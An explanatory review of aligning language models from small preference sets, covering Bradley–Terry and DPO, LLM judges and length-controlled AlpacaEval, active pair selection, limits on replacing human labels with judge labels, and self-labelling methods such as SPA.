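# Aligning language models from very small preference sets: synthetic pairs, choosing what to label, and how many labels are saved

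## Preference pairs, and what a thousand labels buy by ordinary training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, preference alignment, people or a model standing in for them choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that comparisons suit qualities such as politeness or tone, which have no single correct answer for an annotator to write out.

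Preference labels from crowdworkers cost about $300 per thousand comparisons, according to *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), and experts charge more. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to manage with a few dozen to a few thousand labels. Some start from a small labelled seed set and have a model produce more pairs, called synthetic preferences because the label, and usually the answers, come from a model. Others use active selection, in which they estimate which pairs would teach the model most and pay only for those labels. Any claim that either approach saves labels needs a baseline, and the natural one is the same model trained in the ordinary way on a small random set.

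### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on many different models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that reply. The label records this choice as a single bit, without recording whether the person chose the reply for the right name, the caution or the fuller answer.

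Most methods learn from such choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

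A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. Training raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is the score, x the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same and 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 higher. If training changes only the new output layer, it is logistic regression on the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers. For Mistral 7B, a small open model common in this research, that representation has 4,096 dimensions. A thousand yes-or-no labels are fewer than the coefficients to be fitted, so the result depends heavily on what the pretrained model already represents.

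In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty guards against over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the actual quality of the answers falls.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the best possible solution to the penalized problem ties an answer's reward to how much likelier the trained model π makes it than the starting model π_ref does. In symbols, r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Two answers to the same prompt share that extra term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what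 remains into Bradley–Terry gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a gap of 1 in implicit reward means that the winner's probability relative to the loser's has grown about 22,000-fold since the start of training. Over an answer of 300 tokens (word fragments), that is a rise of about 3% per token. Any DPO-trained model can use its implicit reward to score new answers, including its own. Self-labelling methods such as *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) rely on these scores.

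It also matters which model wrote the two answers. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe in their DPO paper, the starting model writes both, so the labels compare answers it actually produces. Developers often reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models. In that case, the DPO paper suggests first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred answers, to narrow the mismatch between its answers and the dataset's.

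### Machine labels and machine marks

An LLM judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers to a prompt. In the first large test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons once ties were left out, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Dubois and colleagues found much lower agreement on everyday instructions. Their pool of judges matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a further crowdworker matched it 66% of the time. A newer judge, GPT-4.1, did about as well in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025). When both it and the human voter named a winner, they agreed in 2,298 of 3,400 comparisons (68%).

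Much of the spread probably comes from how hard the pairs are. In the 2023 test, agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in ability between the two competing models widened. Methods for small seed sets often sample both answers from one model, which puts them near the difficult end. (The known faults of LLM judges, such as a liking for length, come up again under synthetic data.)

A simulated annotator is a judge, a reward model or a stored label that stands in for a person throughout an experiment. AlpacaFarm made the practice popular, with labels at $6 per thousand, and also showed how it can mislead. Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. With that noise, over-optimization appeared just as it did with human labels. With clean labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, it disappeared,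 and picking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, a conclusion that did not hold for human data. So a method that does well with a consistent simulated annotator may have avoided over-optimization that inconsistent human labels would cause.

Most of the scores in this field come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The model under test and GPT-4 Turbo each answer the same 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate, and 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo.

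Long answers inflate the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same two prompts gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with the model rankings of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The remaining difference of about ten points between the two prompts is still larger than many of the gains reported in papers on small preference sets.

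### How big an ordinary preference set is

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. People often cite 33,000 as the number of comparisons, but each ranking yields between 6 and 36, so the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. These comparisons were far from independent, and when the researchers shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so a reward model's accuracy of 65% may be better than it sounds.

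UltraFeedback, the dataset behind much of the work on label saving, nominally falls within the same range. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and counted 340,025 pairs. Researchers mostly use a smaller version with one pair per prompt, or about 60,000 pairs. The "gold" labels came from GPT-4, which scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Kim and colleagues call the subset they use human-annotated, but no person labelled it. AlpacaEval 2.0 also uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, so a model trained on UltraFeedback and tested there is both trained and graded on GPT-4's judgments. The labels do help predict human preferences to some extent. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone predicted the preferred answer in 66.8% of cases, on average, across four datasets of human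 preferences.

*LIMA* (2023) reported competitive results from fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully curated demonstrations, which are complete answers for the model to imitate. The demonstrations include no comparisons between answers, so the results don't show how much a model would improve from a thousand preference labels.

### What the first thousand labels buy

The thousand-label baseline is the same model trained in the ordinary way on about 1,000 labelled pairs drawn at random. Tao, Du and Li (2025) work at this scale in *Limited Preference Data?*, using 1,000 human-labelled pairs as the seed set for a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B.

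Kim and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how ordinary DPO performs at different small dataset sizes, using Mistral 7B and random subsets of UltraFeedback. The last row shows Zephyr, which other developers trained on all of UltraFeedback, with the same base model and fine-tuning data.

| Gold labels | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58% | 4.72% |
| About 500 | 7.85% | 5.53% |
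| About 1,000 | 7.68% | 5.49% |
| 2,000 | 9.03% | 7.68% |
| About 6,000 | 11.37% | 9.32% |
| About 60,000 (Zephyr) | 11.75% | 10.03% |

A thousand labels raised the length-controlled score by a tenth of a percentage point. That gain is negligible, because three random draws of 2,000 labels gave 9.03%, 8.74% and 9.54%, a variation several times as large. Two thousand labels did help, and they also raised the scores of three other models, from Phi-2 to Llama-3-8B, by 1.1 to 2.8 points. With 6,000 labels, the model came most of the way to Zephyr's performance.

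Short training may partly explain the flat start. With three passes over the data in batches of 32, a thousand pairs give about 94 updates, compared with more than 560 for 6,000 pairs.

An older result supports this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, models of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over the data gave no better result than one, while four times as much data helped a lot, so short training was not the cause. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, though according to a footnote this contradicted other internal findings at OpenAI and might be a quirk of the setup. The 2,000 threshold is best read as a finding about GPT-3-era models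 in one experiment.

The closest successor is *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). It used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated annotator and trained newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the study measured how good the pick really was. The gain very closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On the square-root curve, going from 600 to 1,000 comparisons gives about a tenth of the improvement available between 600 and 300,000, and going from 600 to 6,000 gives about 40%.

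The curve is so smooth that there is probably no range below 2,000 comparisons where adding more has no effect. But its lower end is a poor guide to how a small seed set would perform, because Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt. At that rate, 600 comparisons covered two prompts and amounted to a single training update. Someone with 600 labels would normally spread them over hundreds of prompts.

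Human labels show a similar flattening. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a tiny model of 125 million parameters predicted people's choices with 60.4% accuracy after training on a tenth of the labelled data. Accuracy was 65.6% with 40% of the data and 64.9% with half. At a much larger scale, *WorldPM* (2025) trained on up to 15 million preference pairs from public forums and found steady gains at spotting deceptive answers, but no trend on measures of subjective taste.

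### Counting the labels saved

A label-equivalent saving turns a better score into a number of labels:

saving = labels ordinary training needs to reach a score ÷ labels the method needs to reach it

An invented example:

- Ordinary training reaches a win rate of 12% with 3,000 labels.
- The new method reaches 12% with 500 labels, so the saving is 3,000 ÷ 500 = 6.

Savings in practice can be much smaller. *ResponseRank* (2025) used crowdworkers' labels and also estimated how strongly people preferred one answer from how much the annotators agreed. It matched ordinary reward-model training with about 30% fewer pairs, a 1.4-fold saving. That figure counts only pairs and leaves out the extra judgements needed to measure agreement, which in that dataset came from having four people label each pair.

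The ratio is also easily distorted. Calculating it requires a curve for ordinary training, and many papers report only a single point. Where the curve is flat, as it is below a thousand labels in the table above, a tiny gain in score can look like an enormous saving. Even between 2,000 and 6,000 labels, an error of 0.4 points in the win rate shifts the estimate by about 700 labels. Slow growth also inflates the ratio. If the square-root-of-log curve holds, a method that beats ordinary training at 6,000 labels by as much as ordinary training gained between 600 and 6,000 is credited with matching 85,000 labels, a 14-fold saving.

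Methods that need few labels can still need many prompts and a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues start from 2,000 labelled pairs, but their full procedure also uses 58,000 unlabelled prompts. Collecting that many is easy for general chat but may be impossible for, say, a hospital with a few hundred real questions on file. The active-selection pipeline in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) has 30 models answer every prompt and sends only two of the answers for labelling, so the computation spent on the other 28 produces text that is never labelled.

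The labels easiest to overlook are those that someone else collected earlier. An outside reward model or LLM judge may have learned from many human comparisons before the experiment began, and the count of new labels excludes them. The starting model may also have learned from earlier labels. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already tuned by its developer for general use, scored 21.4% before it was trained on any of the 2,000 new labels, nearly three times the Mistral model's score. A saving in labels is most meaningful when the method and the ordinary baseline start from the same model and the method uses no outside judge that the baseline lacks.

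## Theory: how much one comparison can teach, and how far a judge can replace labels

The flat start of the DPO learning curve came from pairs drawn at random, so better-chosen pairs might have taught the model more. Statisticians measure how much an observation contributes to an estimate by its Fisher information, which has a simple form for preference pairs.

### What one label adds

Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d numbers describing the answer (its features), and θ is a list of d unknown weights. Write z for the difference between the two answers' features. Bradley–Terry then gives the first answer a winning chance of p = σ(θ·z). Let h be 1 if the annotator picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to θ is (h − p)z. At the true weights this slope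 averages zero, and its variance is the Fisher information:

information from one label = p(1 − p) z zᵀ

The term zzᵀ is the d × d matrix of products of every two entries of z. Information from independent labels adds up. With many labels, the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights, so doubling the information halves the variance.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For the same z, about 25 labels on a 99-to-1 pair give as much information as one label on an even pair. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares the lopsided case to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, where the result reveals little about how good either player is.

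A label on an evenly matched pair can still teach little, because zzᵀ grows with the square of the length of z. If two answers differ only in a few commas, so that z has length 0.1 and p is close to 0.5, the label contributes about 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. A pair with a z of length 1 contributes 0.09, or 36 times as much, even if one answer wins 90% of the time. Sampling both answers from one model can easily produce pairs that are nearly identical.

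With a single feature, the only way to make two answers more different is to widen the reward gap g between them. The information from one comparison is proportional to g²p(1 − p), which peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. With many features, a pair can be more informative if its answers differ greatly in ways that cancel out, such as a blunt, exact answer and a warm, vaguer one that people like equally well. Labeling that pair helps us estimate how much exactness people will give up for warmth.

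### Choosing a set of pairs

A thousand labels on pairs that differ only in length would give a precise estimate of the weight on length and leave every other weight unknown. D-optimal design, a criterion from classical statistics, avoids this by choosing the set of pairs that maximizes the log determinant of the total information matrix. A larger determinant means that the plausible values of θ fill a smaller volume. For example, suppose there are two features and two labels on even pairs. If both pairs have z = (1, 0), the matrix has 0.5 and 0 on its diagonal, and its determinant is 0. If one pair has z = (1, 0) and the other has z = (0, 1), the diagonal is 0.25 and 0.25, and the determinant is 0.0625.

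Small seed sets are a problem because the determinant is zero whenever there are fewer labels than features, whichever pairs one picks, and a model like Mistral 7B has 4,096 features. The Bayesian version adds a multiple of the identity matrix, which encodes a prior belief that the weights are not very large. In directions about which the labels give no information, the estimate depends only on that belief.

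Adding one more pair to an information matrix I raises the log determinant by

log(1 + p(1 − p) zᵀI⁻¹z)

where zᵀI⁻¹z is the variance remaining in the estimated reward gap between the two answers. An even pair whose gap still has a variance of 4 adds log 2, or 0.69. Once similar pairs have brought that variance down to 0.04, another such pair adds 0.01. A close pair is therefore valuable only while the estimate of its gap is loose.

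Real reward models are not linear in fixed features, so Shen and colleagues use the output of the last hidden layer of the reward model trained so far as φ. They replace the unknown p with the model's own predicted probability p̂ and look for the batch of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the sum of p̂(1 − p̂)zzᵀ. A second version also counts the information from pairs already labelled. After each batch they retrain the whole network. Two simpler rules each use only part of the formula. Entropy sampling takes the pairs with p̂ nearest 0.5 and ignores z, while the other rule maximizes the determinant of the sum of zzᵀ and ignores p̂. In their experiments with simulated annotators, the full criterion did better than either.

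Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so they score each pair by how much the determinant of the whole candidate pool changes when that pair's weight changes slightly, then choose the highest-scoring pairs. Near-duplicate pairs get nearly the same score, so a batch can contain some of the repetition that the determinant was meant to prevent.

### A label count that depends on the problem

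D-optimal design aims for accurate weights, but often one only needs to know which answer is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to identify the generally preferred answer in each pair of a fixed pool. Their algorithm must get every pair right with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few labels as it can.

This changes which pairs are worth labeling. Suppose the estimated reward gap for one pair lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and for another between −0.1 and 0.3. The first interval is much wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second interval includes zero, so either response could still be the winner. D-optimal design and the related G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest prediction variance, consider how wide these intervals are, not where they lie. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm subtracts each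 pair's estimated gap from the half-width of its interval and labels the pair with the largest result.

Their more elaborate algorithm comes with a guarantee. The main term in the number of labels it needs is, up to logarithms,

ρ* = min over λ, max over z, of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (θ·z)²

Here λ is the division of labels among the pairs, and H(λ) is the average information per label under it. The numerator measures how uncertain a pair's gap remains, and the denominator is the square of its true gap. Few labels are needed if every gap in the pool is wide, but halving the gap of the hardest pair can quadruple the number needed.

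Earlier guarantees for active preference learning were worst-case bounds, with error typically shrinking in proportion to d/√T after T labels. These bounds are the same for easy and hard pools, so they can't be used to tell when choosing pairs reduces the number of labels needed. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any equally reliable method needs. ρ* is at most 1.4 times the corresponding term in that bound if no pair in the pool is more lopsided than 90 to 10, but the factor grows to about 13 if some pairs reach 99 to 1.

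They give an example with d pairs that share no features. All but one have a reward gap of 1, and the last has a small gap ε. A G-optimal rule spreads labels almost evenly across the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² of them, while their simpler algorithm needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε at 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example favors their algorithm because only one of the 100 pairs is hard.

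These results can't be used to estimate how many labels a real project needs. The guaranteed algorithm starts with a warm-up whose length grows with d², and for 4,096 features the formula requires more than 20 billion labels before the adaptive stage begins. At the end, the algorithm collects a new label for every query it made in the adaptive stage, because the confidence bound doesn't hold for pairs chosen based on earlier answers. It also assumes that repeated queries about the same pair get independent answers. The result is best used to explain what makes a pool require many labels.

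### Doubt that labels can remove, and disagreement that they cannot

In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 labels go to the pair with a gap of 0.1. People prefer the better answer in that pair 52.5% of the time, so choosing the other answer would lower the share of people who get the one they prefer from 52.5% to 47.5%. That small loss hardly justifies half the labels, but the goal of getting every pair right gives this mistake the same weight as any other.

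A prediction of 50% can mean two different things. The model may not yet know which answer people prefer, or it may know that they are split. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, or reducible, and the second aleatoric, or irreducible. If the model entertains several values of p for a pair, with average p̄, the total variance of the label divides into the two kinds:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

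Let p be the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer in a pair. If the model is certain that p is 0.5, the label's total variance is 0.25, all of it irreducible. If the model instead thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is reducible. One label preferring the first answer would raise the probability that p is 0.9 from 50% to 90%. Entropy sampling gives both pairs the same priority. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) ranks pairs by how much information a label is expected to give about the model's parameters, which is 0 bits for the first pair and 0.53 bits for the second. In practice, people often estimate the reducible part from the spread of predictions among several separately trained reward models.

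Irreducible disagreement limits how many labels can be saved. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) quantifies this limit for logistic regression, the form the linear preference model takes. It studies uncertainty sampling, which, like entropy sampling, labels the examples with predicted probabilities nearest one half. Each of those labels has the maximum p(1 − p) factor of 0.25, while a random label has, on average, the mean factor over the whole pool. The saving is therefore about 0.25 divided by that mean. If the model's probabilities are accurate on average, the saving lies between 1/(4·Err) and 1/(2·Err), where Err is the error rate that remains even with unlimited labels. An error rate of 5% allows a 5- to 10-fold saving, while an error rate of 30% allows at most a 1.7-fold saving.

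Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of the saving for preferences. Two people drawn at random agree on a pair with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time, which implies an average p(1 − p) of 0.135 and a saving of about 1.9. The experts who judged MT-Bench answers in 2023 agreed 81% of the time, excluding ties, which would give a saving of 2.6. These figures assume that feature differences are as large and varied in close pairs as in random pairs. If the close pairs are mostly near-duplicates, the saving will be smaller, and a rule that also selects for large differences could do better.

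The theory applies when there are very many labels, but Mussmann and Liang also tested 21 real classification datasets with up to 1,000 labels each. Where the error rate was below 10%, uncertainty sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random sampling. On artificial data with two heavily overlapping groups, random sampling always needed less than 1.1 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling.

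Annotators may also mislabel ambiguous examples more often. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) tested how such mistakes affect uncertainty sampling on three standard classification datasets, none of them text. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling raised average accuracy over the labelling run by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. Concentrating errors on the hard examples reduced that gain on some datasets and at some noise levels, but uncertainty sampling did not fail in general, even when 30% of labels were wrong. Such noise seems more likely to reduce a small gain than to turn it into a large loss.

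### How far a judge can replace true labels

An LLM judge can label everything, with a few true labels used to correct it, as an alternative to carefully choosing what to label. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many true labels this can save when the aim is to estimate how good a model is, measured by the average true score of its answers. Each answer's true score is 1 or 0, which might record whether the answer is correct or whether an expert prefers it to another model's answer. The judge also scores each answer 1 or 0.

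Averaging the judge's scores alone would build the judge's bias into the result. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the true labels to estimate that bias and subtract it:

estimate = average judge score on a large set + average of (true score − judge score) on a small set

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. On 200 answers that experts have also scored, the judge passes 68% and the experts pass 60%. Subtracting this 8-point difference gives an estimated expert pass rate of 70 − 8 = 62% for the full set. It is easy to collect enough judge scores to make the 70% figure almost exact, but the 8-point correction is still estimated from only 200 answers.

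Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Even with unlimited, optimally weighted judge scores, n true labels give an estimate only as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) true labels would alone. The multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²) is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5, about 2 for 0.7 and 5.3 for 0.9. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better with the same data.

They then showed that if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model itself succeeds, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of each true label. Suppose a model gives good answers 90% of the time and a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would provide no information about which answers are good. In the best case, the judge fails every bad answer.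 Since 10% of its verdicts are wrong, it also fails an equal number of good ones, so half the answers it fails are good. This judge multiplies the value of each true label by 1.8. If its mistakes are instead split evenly between good and bad answers, the multiplier is 1.25.

The correlation formula also applies to comparisons between two models that each win half the time. If the judge errs equally in both directions and agrees with people a fraction a of the time, it reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1/(4a(1 − a)). GPT-4's 85% agreement with experts on MT-Bench would give a factor of 1.96. GPT-4.1 agreed with human voters in 68% of decided comparisons, which gives a factor of only 1.15, or about 13% fewer human labels.

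Dorner and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the best possible factor stayed below two for every model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor a little, to slightly above two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B.

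The limit is higher when the judge is better at judging than the model is at the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of true labels needed by a factor of up to four. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when data is plentiful for training a specialized evaluator. The proof also assumes that the true labels come from a uniformly random sample. Sampling separately from different groups of questions can partly avoid the limit, though in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely reduced the labels needed by more than a factor of two for the strongest models. The same mathematics applies when crowdworkers stand in for experts.

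### From measuring a model to training one

The factor of two does not carry over to training. Measuring a model requires an unbiased estimate of one average, but training can succeed with biased labels as long as they still favor the better answer. Suppose a judge flips 20% of labels at random. A pair that people decide 70 to 30 becomes 62 to 38 in the judge's labels, so most labels still favor the same answer. With enough of these labels, a model would learn the right ranking without any true labels. But an average score computed from them would be too close to 50% and would need correcting.

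More judge labels don't fix systematic mistakes. If the judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers, training on more of its labels will only strengthen that preference in the model. As in the evaluation result, judge labels alone can't reveal this bias, and a correction can only be as accurate as the true labels used to make it.

Xia, Xia and colleagues build the same correction into DPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026). They warn that mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels does not in general remove the bias. With 1,000 human labels and 50,000 AI labels, for example, the human ones make up only about 2% of the training loss. Their method has the judge label the human-labelled pairs too. It computes the DPO loss on those pairs with each set of labels, then subtracts the average difference (judge minus human) from the loss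 on the AI-labelled data. The difference is zero for pairs where judge and human agree, so if they agree on three quarters of 1,000 pairs, the correction comes entirely from the other 250.

The human-labelled answers may also come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. Xia and colleagues then weight each human-labelled pair by how much likelier its two answers are under the model that wrote the AI-labelled data than under the model that wrote the pair. These weights can become so extreme that a few pairs dominate the correction. A 1% difference in probability per token compounds to a factor of 20 over a 300-token answer, and to almost 400 over two such answers. Using the same model to write both sets of answers avoids the problem.

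In experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the corrected methods beat simply mixing clean and AI labels, although for some tasks a model supplied the "human" labels. Xia and colleagues also prove that a second method, which estimates human preference probabilities directly, uses the data as efficiently as possible. But that proof applies only to evaluating a fixed model, so it doesn't give a limit for training comparable to the factor of two.

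*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) examines a related choice between spending a budget on true answers and spending it on human comparisons of AI-generated ones. In the setting it analyses, an estimate based on comparisons alone does not converge on the truth however many are collected, so some true answers are still needed.

### Where the assumptions fail

The information formula treats φ as fixed, but training changes a language model's internal representations, so a pair that looked informative under earlier features may be redundant under the current ones. Shen and colleagues' method also depends on representations that already capture what people care about, and early in a small project there may be too few labels to check whether they do. Liu and colleagues note that no one has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models. Alignment also changes which answers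 the model writes, so labels chosen to settle comparisons among its old answers may provide little information about the new ones. Zhao and Jun do not settle how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that every answer has a place on a single scale. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of weights can reproduce those choices. An algorithm that keeps asking for labels to settle the order would waste money, because no consistent order exists.

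Annotators also differ in how consistent they are and in what they want. A common way to model consistency is to multiply the reward gap by a number c for each annotator, so that p = σ(c θ·z). The information from a label is then c²p(1 − p)zzᵀ. On a close pair, an annotator who is half as consistent provides a quarter of the information, so choosing the annotator can matter as much as choosing the pair.

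Differences in taste can make the same uncertainty irreducible for one reward model and reducible for another. Suppose 60% of users firmly prefer short answers and 40% firmly prefer long ones. A model without information about the user will settle on p = 0.6 for the short answer, and further labels won't help it predict the next person's choice. A model that takes the user into account could learn each person's preference from a label or two. The further labels are therefore useful if the developer wants a model that adapts to each user, but wasted if the developer wants one model for the average user.

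## Experiments in which a model labels its own new pairs

In self-labelling, the model being trained labels its own new preference pairs. If those labels are right more often than not, a small seed set could improve the model a lot, but each later label may also reinforce a flaw the model learned from the seed set.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, label its own new pairs. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 demonstrations written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five, and its best- and worst-graded answers became a preference pair for DPO. Two rounds, with about 4,000 and 7,000 such pairs, raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve.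 The experiment also relied on a different model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, to write the new prompts, and Meta had already tuned that model on more than a million human annotations.

Only a capable model can grade answers in words. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that when small models judge their own answers on subjective datasets, their accuracy falls to chance. SPA avoids this problem by deriving the label from the model's probabilities.

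### How SPA labels a pair

Kim and colleagues start from a Mistral 7B that has learned from chat demonstrations but not from preferences, and from 2,000 gold-labelled pairs. The procedure is short:

1. Train the starting model on the seed set with DPO, in three passes.
2. Take new prompts without labels (8,000 in the first round, 20,000 in the second and 30,000 in the third) and sample two answers to each from the latest model.
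3. Compute the implicit reward of both answers, and label the one with the higher reward as the winner.
4. Train the latest model on these pairs with DPO, in one pass, with softer labels for the pairs that look least reliable. Then return to step 2.

Suppose two sampled answers, A and B, have these invented log-probabilities:

| Answer | Latest model | Starting model | Rise | Implicit reward (β = 0.1) |
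|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −210 | −216 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | −190 | −192 | 2 | 0.2 |

The gap of 0.4 gives A a winning chance of σ(0.4), or 60%, so A becomes the preferred answer. The latest model is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times more likely to write B than A. But B was already more likely before any preference training, perhaps because it is shorter or more conventionally worded, and subtracting each answer's log-probability under the starting model removes that earlier advantage. In the first round, the latest and starting models differ only in training on the seed set, so every new label depends on what the model learned from those 2,000 comparisons.

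The choice of reference model affected the win rate when Kim and colleagues compared several ways of labelling in the second round and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. Implicit rewards measured against the starting model gave a length-controlled win rate of 15.08%, compared with 13.73% for rewards measured against the previous round's model and 12.83% for the latest model's plain probabilities, which use no reference.

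Ordinary DPO treats a 60% winner and a 99% winner alike, which is risky when the labels come from a half-trained model. SPA therefore softens the labels of the least confident 10% of pairs. Confidence here is p, the winning chance that the model in training gives to the labelled winner, measured against the model from the start of the round. At the start these two models are identical and every pair has a p of exactly 0.5, so the softening begins only after a fifth of the training steps. For a softened pair the loss becomes

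loss = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

Ordinary DPO pushes the two rewards apart in proportion to 1 − p, and the softened loss does so in proportion to 0.9 − p. For a doubtful pair with p = 0.5, the softened loss therefore pushes in the same direction but 20% less strongly (0.4 instead of 0.5).

The model that checks the labels was trained from the model that made them, so it probably shares its mistakes. Kim and colleagues try to get a more independent check by extrapolation. They take the change in the model's token scores since the start of the round and extend it by a half in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. The extended scores approximate those of a model trained with a weaker penalty for drift. This takes almost no extra computation, since DPO already computes the scores of both the current model and the model at the start of the round.

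The check is less independent than it sounds, because stretching every reward gap by the same factor would leave the same 10% of pairs at the bottom. The selection changes only because the extrapolated scores must be converted back into probabilities at every token, and this correction differs between answers. After three rounds, SPA scored 14.41% with no softening, 14.70% with plain softening and 15.39% with the extrapolated check. That improvement of about one point is modest, and smaller than the variation between seed sets reported below. Most of SPA's gain comes from the self-labelled pairs.

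### Scores for different seed sizes

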